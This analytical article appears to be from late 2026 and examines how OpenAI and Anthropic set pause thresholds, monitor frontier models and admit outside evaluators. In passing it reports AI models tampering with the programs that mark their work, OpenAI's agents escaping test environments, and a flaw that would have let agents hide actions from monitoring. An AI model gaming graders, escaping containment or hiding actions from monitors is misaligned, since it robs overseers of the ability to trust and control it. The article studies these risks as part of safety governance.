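| 7 August | OpenAI pauses Astra work without stricter controls | Written threshold |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training and holds its largest run | Incident and written threshold |
| August | Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and some training | Probably incidents |
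| 1–3 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and releases it with restrictions | Written threshold |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Incident |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgement after internal tests |
| November–January | Anthropic delays training | Judgement |

Written thresholds contributed to three of the eight actions, all connected with one model's hacking ability, and incidents contributed to four. Relying on incidents worked tolerably in 2026 because the harm was limited, but if a model helps someone make a new pathogen, the first incident could itself be the disaster.

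OpenAI's most definite new trigger comes from its monitoring system. Automated detectors check for signs of trouble inside the model as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough investigators. A likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

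Here the default is to stop, and the people on duty need a reason to continue. Pausing one run for an hour causes little disruption, so OpenAI can tolerate many false alarms of this kind. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses.

### What a capability test can show

A low score on a good test can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove that a model has it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and EU law, makes this distinction. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. It has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed, as with Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached it.

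This precaution becomes less useful when models reach a test's ceiling. Suppose a test has 50 hacking tasks, the hardest of which takes an expert 16 hours. A model that solves 20 of them probably can't carry out an attack that would take an expert weeks, but a model that solves 49 might be limited to tasks only slightly harder than the 16-hour ones or capable of far harder ones. Once every new model solves 49, the company can't rule out danger for any of them. It then has to restrict them all, write harder tasks, or rely on opinion.

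Scores also depend on how the testers treat cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 without cheating, passes 20 by tampering with the program that marks its work, and fails 20. It scores 80% if cheating counts as success and 60% if it counts as failure. If the testers exclude the 20 tasks where it cheated, it scores 60 out of 80, or 75%. The model therefore crosses a 70% threshold under two of the three rules. Counting cheating as failure seems natural in a test of programming, but in a test of hacking, breaking into the marking program is some evidence of the ability being tested. At a minimum, the testers should choose the rule before they see the scores.

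Many thresholds contain no number. In OpenAI's governance framework, the second cyber tier requires "substantial capability uplift" to small organisations, and the second biological tier requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Suppose that making a weapon takes five independent steps and a novice has a 5% chance of completing each. A model that raises each chance to 10% raises the chance of completing all five from about 1 in 3.2 million to 1 in 100,000. An assessor could fairly call that a 32-fold increase or call it negligible. Which is right depends on how many people would try and how many each weapon could kill, and the words "substantial" and "meaningful" don't specify either.

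OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a shared numerical measure called perplexity, combined with other evaluations (People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N pieces of text that actually came next,

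perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Perplexity is continuous, so it has no ceiling like that of a list of tasks. But it depends on how a model divides text into pieces. If two models each give a whole passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, they predict it equally well, yet a model that divides it into 50 pieces has a perplexity of 4, while one that divides it into 100 has a perplexity of 2.

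Laboratories could correct for this by measuring per character on an agreed text, provided that no model had trained on it. Even so, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity measures general ability, so two models with the same value could differ greatly at hacking.

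Altman and Brockman suggest basing the first threshold on monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Developers would have to show that they can still supervise a model, which may be easier to test than everything the model might be able to do.

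### A comparison with Lee County

| | Evacuation threshold in Lee County | Critical cyber threshold at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What people observe | The forecast chance of six feet of surge | Test results and expert opinion |
| Who observes it | The National Hurricane Center | OpenAI's staff and the testers it admits |
| Where the line is | 10% | A description in words |
| Who decides | County officials | OpenAI's leadership, after internal advice |
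| Who pays for a false alarm | Residents, businesses and the officials' reputations | OpenAI, its investors and its customers |
| Who may override | The same officials | The same leadership, which can also revise the threshold |

Both thresholds leave the decision to people who can decline to act. But in Lee County, outsiders could see the plan and the forecast, so reporters could later show how long officials had waited. If a developer's leaders waited days or months to act on a worrying test result, outsiders might never learn of it.

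The Hurricane Center also gains nothing from a low forecast, whereas a developer's testers work for the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI reduced this problem in August by promising to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, though it chose the organisations.

Hurricane planners can count back from the expected arrival of the winds to find the latest time an evacuation can safely start. AI developers have no comparable deadline, because nobody can forecast exactly when a model will become dangerous. The best substitute is a safety margin, such as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, and its size is largely a guess.

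False alarms may harm developers less than they fear. OpenAI says its August measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, 11 days after they began trading. Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's rise shows only that investors did not obviously punish the company. If a developer misses a real danger, people outside the company may bear most of the loss, which gives its leaders a reason to set their private threshold too high.

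### Flexible rules and lone pauses

Defenders of flexible thresholds can point out that a rule written in 2024 around a particular test score would by now have stopped harmless models or missed dangerous ones. The July attack was of a kind that OpenAI's cyber threshold did not cover, and in that case management's judgement was stricter than the written rule. Anthropic also paused some work and delayed training after dropping its pledge to pause.

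Their other argument is that a developer who pauses alone hands the lead to someone less careful. Amodei writes, according to WPXI, that American developers are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months.

Suppose a pause would cause a loss of 10 and a catastrophe a loss of 200. By the action threshold from the first section, a pause that would fully prevent the catastrophe is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. If four developers are equally likely to cause it and only one pauses, the pause averts a quarter of the expected loss, so the threshold rises to 20%, even before counting any harm from losing the lead.

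This reasoning is sound for dangers that any developer might release into the world, but much weaker for accidents inside one company. When OpenAI's agents escape from its test environment, a pause by OpenAI prevents all of that harm, whatever its rivals do. Most of the 2026 pauses dealt with the risk of such accidents, so the fear of falling behind was not a good reason to avoid pausing.

Critics reply that a rule does not bind a developer when it matters if the developer can rewrite it. Anthropic had pledged to pause, but it removed the pledge before any model required a pause that would have seriously hurt the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributed this change to competitive pressure. In *Our updated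 Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

California's SB 53 closes part of the gap by allowing fines for large developers that fail to follow their published frameworks. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. It could keep this freedom and still bind itself by promising not to apply a looser version to any model already in training.

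By the end of November, leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for rules that they could not change alone. In an essay presented as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown, Amodei called for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Altman and Brockman published their proposal for common standards a few hours later. They argued that shared thresholds would keep careful companies from falling behind, and complained that OpenAI had paused without knowing whether others applied comparable standards. They left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

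OpenAI has also begun to shift the burden of proof. Development under a capability threshold continues unless tests suggest danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to argue convincingly that continuing is safe or else stop, so an uninformative test counts against going ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. For now the company treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". By November it required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, although it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

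### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Altman promised to match it. The developers' thresholds lack an observer who does not answer to the company, and such evaluators could fill that role.

In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they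 assess.

With this access, METR soon made a finding that outsiders could not have made. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have the year before. A safeguard that takes three months to build also has to cope with twice as much change in the model by the time it is ready.

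OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

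In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's team has four months and Transluce has six weeks. OpenAI can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

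Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors has access to OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. The company answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen (Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). A first trial with limited access is a reasonable way to begin, but it is much less than Altman offered in September, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard it as a retreat.

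In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had only limited access but still found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when they published in October.

Evaluators can find a missing safeguard and publicise it, but the companies still decide whether to train or release a model. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would see how test results inform release decisions.
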